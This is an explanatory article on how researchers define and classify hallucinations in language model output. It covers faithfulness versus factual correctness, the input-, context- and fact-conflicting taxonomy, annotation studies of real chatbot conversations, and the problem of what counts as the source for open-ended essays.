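# Fact-conflicting output in open-ended text from language models, and why truth is hard to define and check

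## Language models, sources and the origin of the word hallucination

In research on artificial intelligence, *hallucination* is the usual name for language model output that conflicts with the facts or with a text the output had to follow. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. When a user asks a chatbot to summarize a news article, the summary may contain a detail that the article lacks, which anyone can find by comparing the two. When the user asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War, the essay may put a treaty in the wrong year, and the request includes no text to check the date against. Researchers developed their definitions for translation and summarization, where there is always a source text, and later applied the word to essays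 and free answers. They now sort errors by whether the output conflicts with the input, the model's own earlier text, or the facts, but they still rely on the older terms.

### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes how developers usually choose them. Developers start with a vocabulary of every single character, then repeatedly add the most frequent sequence of two entries as a new entry until the vocabulary reaches its target size. For any preceding text, the model estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend on the text and on the model's *weights*, the numerical settings that training has fixed.

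*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) illustrates training with a network that has a vocabulary of four letters (h, e, l, o) and a single training text, "hello". After the letter "h", the network at first gives "e" a score of 2.2 and "o" a score of 4.1. The next letter in the text is "e", so training adjusts every weight slightly to raise the score of "e", perhaps to 2.3, and lower the others. This repeats many times, until the letters that actually come next get the highest scores. Today's models use tokens instead of letters, and most use a different network design, the transformer, but the first and largest stage of training uses the same signal, the token that came next in the training text.

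To write, the program runs the model on the user's prompt, picks one token from the resulting distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt of *m* tokens and a continuation of *n* tokens, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the probability of the whole as

$$P(x_{1:m+n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m+n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}),$$

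that is, the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each computed from everything before it.

The rule for picking each token changes the text a good deal. Holtzman and colleagues compared several rules on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. All of them use only the model's probabilities. Searching for the most probable continuation gave text that ran in loops. Drawing at random from the full distribution gave incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have a sizeable share of the probability. Their own rule, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold *p*.

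Facts can enter a language model's output only through the prompt and the weights. Serrano and colleagues give the example "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year ...". Many continuations would be fluent, including 1501, but a model that predicts such text well has to give 1776 a high probability. Training on prediction therefore also encodes information about the world in the weights. The field calls this *parametric knowledge*, after "parameters", another word for weights. The program has no list of these facts to look up. Serrano and colleagues explain in a footnote that the closest thing to a fact in the model is the weights' encoding of which words tend to follow a given beginning.

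A language model generates text without checking whether it is true, and it produces correct and incorrect dates by the same calculation. Many current products first search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt. This changes the probabilities of the next words, often making accurate text more likely, but the model still generates text in the same way. Developers have to add a separate component to check the finished text against those pages.

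Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result with a small trial in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to fitting the model to its training text, rather than to the word-by-word procedure. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as the product above, so they give the token-by-token view no more weight than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Their proof links generating text to the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Under their assumptions, a model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when used as a classifier. Where the facts follow no pattern, as with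 birthdays, sorting must often fail, even if the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays after this first stage of training is at least 20%. Later training can teach a model to decline such questions, though Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests, which gives no credit for "I don't know", discourages this.

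Predicting what people will write is also a different aim from stating what is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) illustrates this with sentences about what someone ate for lunch. After the word "tuna", "sandwich" is a good prediction of what a person will type, but most sentences about someone's lunch would be false if a program made them up at random.

### Tasks with a source and open-ended tasks

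Holtzman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of writing task. In *directed* generation, the output is a constrained transformation of the input, such as a translation, a summary, or a match report written from a table of scores. In *open-ended* generation, the input limits what can follow but leaves a lot of freedom, as when a model continues a story. They place some tasks, such as dialogue with a practical goal, between the two.

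Truth mattered little in the open-ended tasks of that period. One of the prompts in Holtzman and colleagues' paper is a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) wrote that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". Models were expected to invent, and invention counted as a fault only when they had a document to follow.

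People now ask language models for answers and essays far more often than for unicorn stories, and the meaning of the term has broadened as a result. Here *open-ended generation* means writing for which the prompt sets a topic or question but does not supply the content of the answer. A *source* is a text given to the model that its output should follow. An essay on the First World War has no source in this sense, but readers still expect it to be true, which they don't expect of a unicorn story.

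### How the word came to mean false statements

The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it had a positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Baker and Kanade on sharpening images, in which a program "hallucinates" plausible detail that the original picture lacks. In 2015, Karpathy applied the word to a language model he had trained on Wikipedia. The model's imitation articles included a link to a Yahoo page that did not exist, and he wrote that the model "just hallucinated it". This casual use is closer to today's meaning than the technical definitions that came next, because the link had no source text to depart from.

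Those began with machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) gave the name to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Later work cites the paper as Lee et al., after another of its authors. Its test, restated in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), was to alter an input sentence slightly and see whether the quality of the translation collapsed. On clean input such failures are rare, much rarer than unsupported content in summaries. The definition doesn't depend on whether the translation is true. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" is translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." A reader can tell that this is wrong by comparing it with the source, without knowing what either man did.

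Research on summarization raised the question of truth. Maynez and colleagues defined a summary as hallucinated if any part of it is not supported by the document, and had trained annotators look for such parts in summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, four generated by different systems and one that a BBC journalist had written as the article's opening sentence. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the generated summaries contained hallucinated content, as did 77% of the journalists' sentences.

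The journalists added things they knew about the story that the rest of the article did not mention. These additions are hallucinations by the definition, though they were presumably true. For the systems, annotators checked the unfaithful summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the material added from outside the document was wrong. Those percentages describe systems from 2020 and are no guide to current ones. But "not in the document" and "false" are still different properties, even though they coincided most of the time in those systems' summaries. Maynez and colleagues considered a true addition acceptable if it makes for a better summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this.

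Ji and colleagues then defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, and this became the standard wording. The definition still assumes a source, but their survey also covers systems that answer questions in free text. For these systems, the survey reports, the literature treats "world knowledge" as the source. This changes the definition's meaning, because text that is unfaithful to the world is false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe the same shift in later work, where "source" expands to include knowledge bases and general knowledge, often without explicit acknowledgment.

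By 2023 the Merriam-Webster dictionary defined a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response". Kalai and colleagues also use the word to mean plausible falsehoods. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines it more broadly, as content that lacks factual support, is inconsistent with itself, or contradicts the available evidence.

Some recent papers still use the narrower sense. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with a given source or unsupported by it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats hallucination and factuality as separate concepts. Factuality requires an outside authority on the truth, whereas hallucination depends on whether the answer matches the evidence the model should have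 used. Two papers from the same year can therefore report "hallucination rates" that measure different things. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher in summarization might call this reply a hallucination, while one who works on open questions might call it correct.

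### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*Faithfulness* means that the output agrees with a given source, whether or not the source is true. *Factual correctness* means that the output agrees with the world, whether or not a given source mentions the matter. Many papers use "factuality" to mean factual correctness, but Ji and colleagues point to work that measures factuality against the source document, which makes it the same as faithfulness.

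Suppose a museum leaflet reads: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." The leaflet has the year wrong; the landing was in July 1969. Here are four sentences a model might write when summarizing the leaflet.

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the leaflet | True |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | yes | yes |
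| Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968. | yes | no |
| The crew came down in the Pacific Ocean. | no | yes |
| Michael Collins walked on the Moon. | no | no |

A summarizer that repeats the leaflet's wrong year has summarized the leaflet faithfully. If a model gave the same sentence in answer to "When did Apollo 11 land?", with no leaflet in the prompt, the sentence would be an error and the middle column of the table would not apply.

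The two unfaithful sentences are different kinds of hallucination in the terms of Ji and colleagues. The claim that Collins walked on the Moon is *intrinsic* because it contradicts the leaflet. The sentence about the splashdown is *extrinsic* because the leaflet does not mention the Pacific, and so neither supports nor contradicts it. Either kind can be true or false. A summary that gave the year as 1969 would be correct, but the date would be an intrinsic hallucination because the leaflet gives a different year. A claim that the splashdown was in the Indian Ocean would be extrinsic and false.

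The use of these terms also varies. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document, even if it does not contradict the document. One of their systems, given an article about Zac Goldsmith's current candidacy, called him a "former London mayoral candidate". They count this as intrinsic because the words come from the article, although the article does not establish whether he had stood before. The same error would probably be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' test. Kalai and colleagues define intrinsic errors as those that contradict the user's prompt, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic errors as those that contradict the training data or external reality. In this newer usage, an extrinsic hallucination is a false statement rather than one that the source neither confirms nor contradicts.

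### Terms used in checking

A sentence can be only partly right. "Apollo 11 landed in 1968 with three men aboard" gives the right number of crew but the wrong year. Most checking methods therefore first break text into *atomic claims*, each stating a single proposition that a checker can assess without the surrounding text.

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The leaflet entails that Collins stayed in orbit, contradicts the claim that he walked on the Moon, and is neutral on the claim about the Pacific. Researchers train classifiers to assign these three labels. Maynez and colleagues compared such a classifier's scores with their annotators' judgements. The rank correlation (1 would be perfect) was 0.43 for faithfulness and 0.26 for factual correctness. For a common measure of word overlap with the journalist's sentence, the correlations were 0.20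 and 0.13. The classifier's lower correlation for factual correctness is unsurprising because it had only the article to check against.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two labellers, human or automatic, agree beyond what chance would give. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

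The correction for chance agreement matters when most claims are true. Suppose two people each mark 90 of the same 100 claims as true and agree on 86 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.22.

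## Conflict with the input, with earlier text and with the facts

A checker can compare a model's sentence with what the user supplied, with what the model has already written, or with what people know about the world. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations by which of these comparisons fails. Their survey first appeared in 2023, two years before its journal publication, and later papers have often borrowed its three types:

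- *Input-conflicting*: the output "deviates from the source input provided by users".
- *Context-conflicting*: the output conflicts with something the model itself generated earlier.
- *Fact-conflicting*: the output is "either inconsistent with established world knowledge or cannot be verified by it".

"Context" here means the model's own earlier text, whether in the same answer or further up the conversation.

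### The three examples

In the input-conflicting example, a user asks for a summary of a short passage about playing basketball with "my friend Hill". The model's summary begins "Lucas and I love playing basketball", which would be reasonable if the name were right. A checker needs only the passage to find the mistake, and an encyclopedia would not help because it doesn't contain information about the user's friends.

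Zhang and colleagues divide the user's input into a task instruction ("summarize the following") and a task input (the passage). Output can conflict with either. The name Lucas contradicts the task input, while translating the passage instead of summarizing it would conflict with the instruction.

In the example of context-conflict, the user asks about the commissioner of the NBA, the American professional basketball league. The model names Adam Silver, says he is concerned about players' health, and then writes that "Stern's words and actions" clash with that concern. Stern was an earlier commissioner, whom the answer had not mentioned. Even a reader who knows neither man can see that the name has changed.

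In the fact-conflicting example, the user asks who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was. The model answers Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. The question does not contain the answer, and the model's one-sentence reply is consistent with itself, so the checker has to find a genealogy and trust it. Zhang and colleagues give this lack of an authoritative reference as one reason research on language models concentrates on fact-conflicting output. Many references exist, but it is difficult to choose the right one for a given prompt and answer.

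### What "deviates" and "conflicting" cover

Text can deviate from a source without contradicting it. Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji. The survey calls this "a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination", but the only reason it gives is that the paragraphs never mention this detail, which makes the answer an addition rather than a contradiction. The term "input-conflicting" therefore covers both Lucas, an intrinsic hallucination under the older terms of Ji and colleagues, and Eihei-ji, an extrinsic one.

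Leaving something out is also a deviation in the ordinary sense of the word. The summary about Lucas omits the hours the friends spend on the court, but this isn't an error, because a summary has to omit things. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the ambiguity by naming contradiction, unsupported addition and omission separately. They count an addition as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the given text, and exempt tasks that seek new information. Under that rule, the Eihei-ji answer is an error if the user wanted to know what the paragraphs say. If the user wanted to know where the mentor went, and supplied the paragraphs as background, only the truth of the answer matters.

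This matters a lot for open-ended writing. A one-line request for an essay on the First World War contains almost none of the essay's content, so if additions counted as input-conflicting, nearly every sentence in the essay would be a hallucination. For such a request, the definition is usable only if "deviates" means contradicting what the user wrote or failing to do what the user asked.

"Fact-conflicting" has a similar problem. In the survey's list of definitions, the term includes content that established knowledge cannot verify, but the paragraph explaining the type first describes it only as text that "contradicts established world knowledge". Later in that paragraph, Zhang and colleagues choose the wider definition and treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. They do this to keep the standard clear and usable, and acknowledge that other researchers disagree.

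Suppose a model adds that Dulce used to sing to the young Afonso at night. Probably no chronicle confirms this or rules it out. The sentence is fact-conflicting under the survey's wider wording, even though it conflicts with no known fact, but acceptable under the narrower one. Two annotators who followed different wordings in the survey would therefore report different numbers of fact-conflicting hallucinations in the same biography.

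### Sentences that fit two types

The survey's examples are simple because each appears to fail only one comparison, but other sentences are harder to classify.

One such case is a false statement by the user. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt's context says Google was founded in 2001 instead of 1998. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, answering 1998 is input-conflicting and answering 2001 is fact-conflicting, so either year alone counts as a hallucination. The model can avoid both labels by saying that the text gives 2001 but Google was founded in 1998.

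When the context conflicts with known facts, *The Map of Misbelief* requires the model to follow the context. This works for a summary, but not for a question in which the user has misremembered a date. Zhang and colleagues' three definitions don't include a rule for choosing between context and facts, whereas Liu and colleagues include a "conflict policy" in their unified definition.

The false statement can also be hidden in a question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic example from psychology: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If a model answers "two", the answer agrees with the question and contradicts nothing the model wrote before. To check it as an atomic claim, someone has to expand it to "Moses took two animals of each kind on the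 ark", which contradicts the story and attributes the user's mistake to the model. The better reply, that it was Noah, contradicts the question, so it is input-conflicting under a strict reading of the first definition.

A true fact that a summary adds but its source lacks, such as the Pacific splashdown missing from the leaflet, is input-conflicting by the reasoning Zhang and colleagues apply to Eihei-ji. A "hallucination rate" that adds up all three types therefore includes true statements along with false ones, and a reader cannot tell from it how many are false.

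Self-contradiction is the only type that a checker can establish from the text alone. Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so at least one is false, but the contradiction does not show which. If an essay dates the Moon landing to 1968 and later to 1969, the first date is wrong, but if it gives 1968 and later 1970, both are wrong. If it gives 1968 every time, a checker that looks only for contradictions will miss the error.

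The definition applies to the later of two contradictory statements, since that is the one that conflicts with "previously generated information". In the essay that gives 1968 and then 1969, it therefore applies to the true sentence. It also applies to any sentence that corrects an earlier mistake in the same answer, even though the correction improves the answer. If the contradictory statements are about the world, the false one is also fact-conflicting, as long as established knowledge covers the matter. The types are therefore better treated as three separate tests, which a sentence can pass or fail in any combination. To assign each error exactly one type, an annotator needs a rule about which test takes priority, and the definitions don't give one.

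### How later papers changed the definitions

Some later papers repeat the types almost unchanged. *Drowzee* (2024), which presents a method for testing models, still distinguishes contradicting the task instruction from contradicting the task input, and its example of context-conflict is again a text that switches between two people. Others keep the names but change what they cover. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the types to telecommunications in *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications*, and *OnionEval* (2025) uses them in a benchmark for smaller models. Two papers on detecting false answers also restate them: Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, and Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*.

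| Paper | Input-conflicting | Context-conflicting | Fact-conflicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | deviates from the user's input | conflicts with the model's earlier text | contradicts world knowledge, or cannot be verified by it |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | fails to address the user's input adequately | conflicts with the model's earlier text, "though factually correct" | conflicts with verifiable facts |
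| *OnionEval* | does not align with the input or prompt, often because the model misread the task | inconsistent with the model's own outputs | conflicts with widely accepted facts |
| Yang and colleagues | inconsistent with the user's instructions or task input | contradicts contextual information that the user provided | contradicts established world knowledge |
| Liew and colleagues | deviates significantly from the query or the source | contradiction within a single generated text | contradicts established world knowledge |

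Yang and colleagues instead define context-conflicting output as output that contradicts text from the user, though they describe the same cause as Zhang and colleagues, a model losing track in a long conversation. Under this definition, the wrong name in the basketball summary would be both context-conflicting and input-conflicting, since their first type includes contradicting the task input. The switch from Silver to Stern was meant to illustrate context-conflict, but it no longer fits that type because it contradicts nothing the user supplied.

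The telecommunications paper illustrates its types with requests to count the letter "t" in "Artificial Intelligence". In the context-conflicting example, the model correctly finds both letters and then contradicts this in its conclusion. The phrase "though factually correct" can apply only to the first half of that answer, because the conclusion gives the wrong number of letters and is therefore fact-conflicting too.

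All four later papers in the table exclude unverifiable content from the fact-conflicting type. Liew and colleagues also illustrate input-conflict with summaries that contain details absent from the source. Oddly, this makes an invented detail that nobody can check a hallucination in a summary but not in an essay. Under Zhang and colleagues' wider definition, it is a hallucination in both.

The input-conflicting type has also come to include answers that are merely unhelpful. In the telecommunications paper's example, the user asks for the number of "t"s and gets a description of the subfields of artificial intelligence. Zhang and colleagues would probably accept this as a misunderstanding of the instruction, but they distinguish several other problems from hallucination. One is ambiguity, as when a model replies to "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of a European country".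 Another is incompleteness, as when instructions for changing a tire promise four steps and give two. A third is declining to answer a question the model should be able to answer. All three replies fail to address the user's input adequately, so they would be hallucinations under a literal reading of the telecommunications paper's definition.

Kim and colleagues argue for the opposite treatment of declining to answer. They define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes "I don't know" and answers that openly express doubt. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said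 their own work had done so.

Other classifications are broader still. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility when language model applications fail, lists five types of hallucination, including accurate but unresponsive answers and "ethical violation", the breach of a stated norm. Older terms have also changed meaning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' context-conflict. It cites Ji and colleagues for this, although their survey uses the term for output that contradicts the source.

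### Factuality and faithfulness as the main division

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, group these conflicts into two types. *Factuality hallucinations* conflict with the real world, while *faithfulness hallucinations* depart from the user's input or make the output inconsistent with itself.

A *factual contradiction*, one of two forms of factuality hallucination, conflicts with known facts by naming the wrong thing or getting a relation wrong. The survey's example is an answer that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's, and with inventing the light bulb, though he only improved earlier designs. Which of the two errors a sentence contains depends on how one reads it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model calls Urraca of Castile the mother of Afonso II, but she was his wife.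 The model either named the wrong woman as his mother or misstated Urraca's relation to him.

A *factual fabrication* is a claim that established knowledge cannot verify. For example, Huang and colleagues classify the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" as a fabrication because there is no evidence that such an animal existed. Many readers would call the claim false, but separate labels for contradiction and fabrication let an annotator record which one occurred. Zhang and colleagues' single fact-conflicting label does not.

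Faithfulness hallucinations have three subtypes, which Huang and colleagues illustrate as follows:

- *Instruction inconsistency*: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that the capital is Paris.
- *Context inconsistency*: a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in mountain ranges.
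- *Logical inconsistency*: in solving 2*x* + 3 = 11, the model correctly reaches 2*x* = 8, divides both sides by 2, and concludes that *x* = 3.

The scheme separates misunderstanding a request from misreporting a document, both of which Zhang and colleagues call input-conflicting. But in this scheme "context" means the text supplied to the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own earlier text. This difference may explain why Yang and colleagues' definition of context-conflict includes the user's information.

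The scheme also broadens the meaning of "faithfulness". In the narrower sense, an essay written without a source can be neither faithful nor unfaithful, but in Huang and colleagues' sense it is unfaithful if it contradicts itself. The types also still overlap. If a model divides 8 by 2 and gets 3, the result is inconsistent with the previous step, but it is also false arithmetic on its own.

### The three types in real conversations

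Most collections of labelled hallucinations contain errors that researchers provoked or obtained with prepared questions. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead labelled conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. They started from a public collection of one million conversations recorded between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, and removed toxic ones and those with very short or very long questions. They also excluded groups of conversations that mainly involved stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. From the rest they drew 400 conversations, or 800 question-reply pairs.

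Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and assigned each one to a single type from Zhang and colleagues' scheme.

| Type | Replies | Share of hallucinated replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-conflicting | 157 | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | 85 | 33.9% |
| Context-conflicting | 9 | 3.6% |

The overall rate is a poor guide to current systems, because the replies came from 25 models from 2023 and nearly half of the conversations were with one of them, Vicuna-13B. The distribution of types also depends on what Ren and colleagues selected. Questions averaged 20 tokens, which is too short to include much of a document, so most of the 85 input conflicts were probably failures to do what the user asked rather than misreported sources. Replies averaged 134 tokens and no conversation went beyond two exchanges, so there were few chances for self-contradiction. The nine cases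 found are too few, and the texts too short, to predict how often it occurs in a long essay.

Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations. Their Fleiss's kappa, a measure like Cohen's for more than two labellers, was 0.591 for whether a reply contained a hallucination. Ren and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement. A lead annotator settled the disagreements, and one annotator then labelled the other 200 conversations alone. Ren and colleagues give no agreement figure for the type of hallucination, so the study does not show whether a second team would reach the same counts of 157, 85 and 9.

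Their published examples suggest that it might not. In one, the user asks whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains when lifted to 100 metres. The model gives the same formula for both energies, mass times gravity times height, and then concludes that they differ. The annotators labelled this fact-conflicting because the energies are equal, but the conclusion also contradicts the model's own formulas. In another example, the model sets up the right equation for the price of a bat and a ball and then derives steps that do not follow. The annotators labelled this one context-conflicting, although the algebra is also false.

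In the input-conflicting example, a user asks for instructions for making amphetamine, and the model responds with a general description of the drug. The published explanation contains no claim that the description is inaccurate. The label means only that the model did not do what the user asked, which many developers would prefer in this case.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether six language models could assign the types. They gave the models the hallucinated replies, told them that each contained a hallucination, and asked for one of the three labels. The prompt explained input-conflict as "the model does not answer the question", which is narrower than Zhang and colleagues' definition. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 is high only when a model finds most cases of a type and is usually right when it uses that label. The last column averages the three scores, weighted by how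 common each type is. The bottom row shows the scores for calling everything fact-conflicting, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Input | Context | Fact | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.1 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.1 | 12.0 | 75.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 8.0 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.5 | 11.8 | 65.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 50.2 | 21.6 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
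| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.5 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Always "fact-conflicting" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 48.1 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the models do relatively well on fact-conflicting hallucinations, but most of that advantage comes from how common the type is. Only Gemma-3-27B beat the constant answer on these cases, by about two points, and both Qwen models had a lower weighted average than the constant answer. The context scores are based on nine cases. The models also saw each question and reply separately in this test, so they could not have spotted a contradiction with the first reply. Adding the first exchange raised Gemma's context score from 0 to 13.1 but lowered its input score from 60.1 to 44.7.

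These models are now old, and stronger ones may do better, but part of the difficulty lies in the error types themselves. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, insert a specified type of error into correct text, and filtered the results automatically. Two annotators then checked 1,240 of these examples against the type's definition and some additional criteria. About 66% passed, and the annotators agreed on about 81%. A detector that Xu and colleagues trained on examples produced this way still noticeably confused contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output.

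## What the input is when a model answers an open question or writes an essay

To find a conflict with the input, a checker must first identify the input. For a summary, it is the document being summarized. But a user might instead ask a model to "Write an essay on why the Western Roman Empire fell". One essay might blame outside pressure, arguing that the West was still prosperous in the 370s, until the Huns drove other peoples across its borders and it lost the provinces whose taxes paid for the army. Another might blame internal decline, arguing that civil wars and a shrinking economy had weakened the state for generations and the invasions only completed its collapse. Historians have defended versions of both. The essays contradict each other about the fourth-century economy, so at least one of them contains an error, but both do what the user asked.

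The prompt contains a claim, that the empire fell. Some historians describe a gradual transformation instead, and an essay that agreed with them would contradict the prompt's wording. But the prompt names no cause, date or person, so a reader can't use it to check what the essay says about them.

### The argument that an open answer has no source

The case for saying that such an essay has no source has four premises:

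1. Checking faithfulness requires a source that contains the content.
2. An open prompt fixes a topic and leaves the content free.
3. The content comes from training.
4. The training data are too large, too contradictory and often too secret to serve as the source.

If all four hold, nobody can check the essay for faithfulness, so a checker has to compare it with the facts to find errors.

The first premise follows from the meaning of faithfulness, and the two Roman essays illustrate the second. The third holds for a model that works only from the prompt and its weights, but not for one that searches the web before writing. The fourth combines three obstacles that are not equally serious.

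The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which its developers publish, are too large for a person to read, but a computer can search all of the text for an exact phrase in seconds. The data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, according to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 26,000 years to read them.

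Contradictions in the training data are a harder problem. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), cites a study in which Google searches returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. These were search results rather than training data, but developers take much of their training text from the same web. Some of the conflicts the survey describes are only apparent, as when two pages disagree about George Washington's occupation because one is about the president and the other about a jazz trombonist. Others are real, and if a corpus contains both a claim and its denial, we can't tell from the corpus which one an essay should have followed.

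Most companies that develop language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it, but each company can search its own.

Another reason doesn't depend on the fourth premise. If a model had learned everything it can say about Rome from one nineteenth-century history that was short, consistent and in every library, a checker could compare the model's essay with the book line by line. This would show how well the model reproduces the book. But the user asked why the empire fell, not what that historian thought, so the essay was never supposed to follow the book, even though its content came from there.

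### The candidates for the input

Several other texts could count as the input to the Roman essay. The table applies each candidate to one false sentence, "Odoacer deposed the last emperor in the West in 467." The correct year is 476.

| Taken as the input | What a hallucination would be | Is "467" one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the prompt | a contradiction of the request, or a failure to carry it out | no, because the prompt gives no date |
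| System instructions | a breach of the developer's standing instructions | no, unless they happen to give the date |
| Conversation so far | a contradiction of an earlier message | only if an earlier message gives another year |
| Retrieved pages | a contradiction of the pages, or an addition to them | yes if they give 476, no if they give 467 |
| Training data | a statement that the training text does not support | depends on whether any document gives 467 |
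| The world | a false statement | yes |

System instructions are text that a developer places before the user's first message, for example to keep answers short or make them suitable for schoolchildren. They mostly govern form, so a model could follow them, stay on topic and still get every date in an essay wrong.

The conversation sometimes contains a source. If the user pasted lecture notes two messages earlier and asks for an essay based on them, the notes are a source the essay has to follow. If the user pasted them for help with spelling and then asked for an essay, it is unclear whether the essay has to follow them. The model's own earlier messages are also part of the conversation, so an essay that repeats a wrong date from one of them is consistent with its input.

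Retrieved pages and training data can both contain the date, but the verdict depends on which pages the search returned or which documents the developer collected. Only the last row gives the verdict the reader of the essay needs. It also replaces the input with something that isn't a text, so the checker has to consult an encyclopedia, an archive or an expert.

In response to this variety, Liu and colleagues argue in their unified definition of hallucination that anyone alleging a hallucination should first specify the reference world, the inputs the model could see and the rule for conflicts between them. They distinguish an error, a property of the output, from a hallucination, a property of the world that the output takes for granted. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but it leaves open which reference world to choose for an essay.

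### HalluLens and the training data as the standard

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, choose the training data as the reference for answers to open questions. They keep the intrinsic and extrinsic types from Ji's 2022 survey but redefine both. An *intrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the input context. An *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input context neither supports nor refutes it. They define *factuality* separately, as the correctness of an answer according to an established outside reference. They object to Zhang and colleagues' fact-conflicting type and Huang and colleagues' factuality type because both merge hallucination with factuality.

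Bang and colleagues give the example of a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because the Paris Games had taken place, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, since it agrees with what the model learned. An answer of Cape Town would be an extrinsic hallucination. If the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers Paris, the true answer is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

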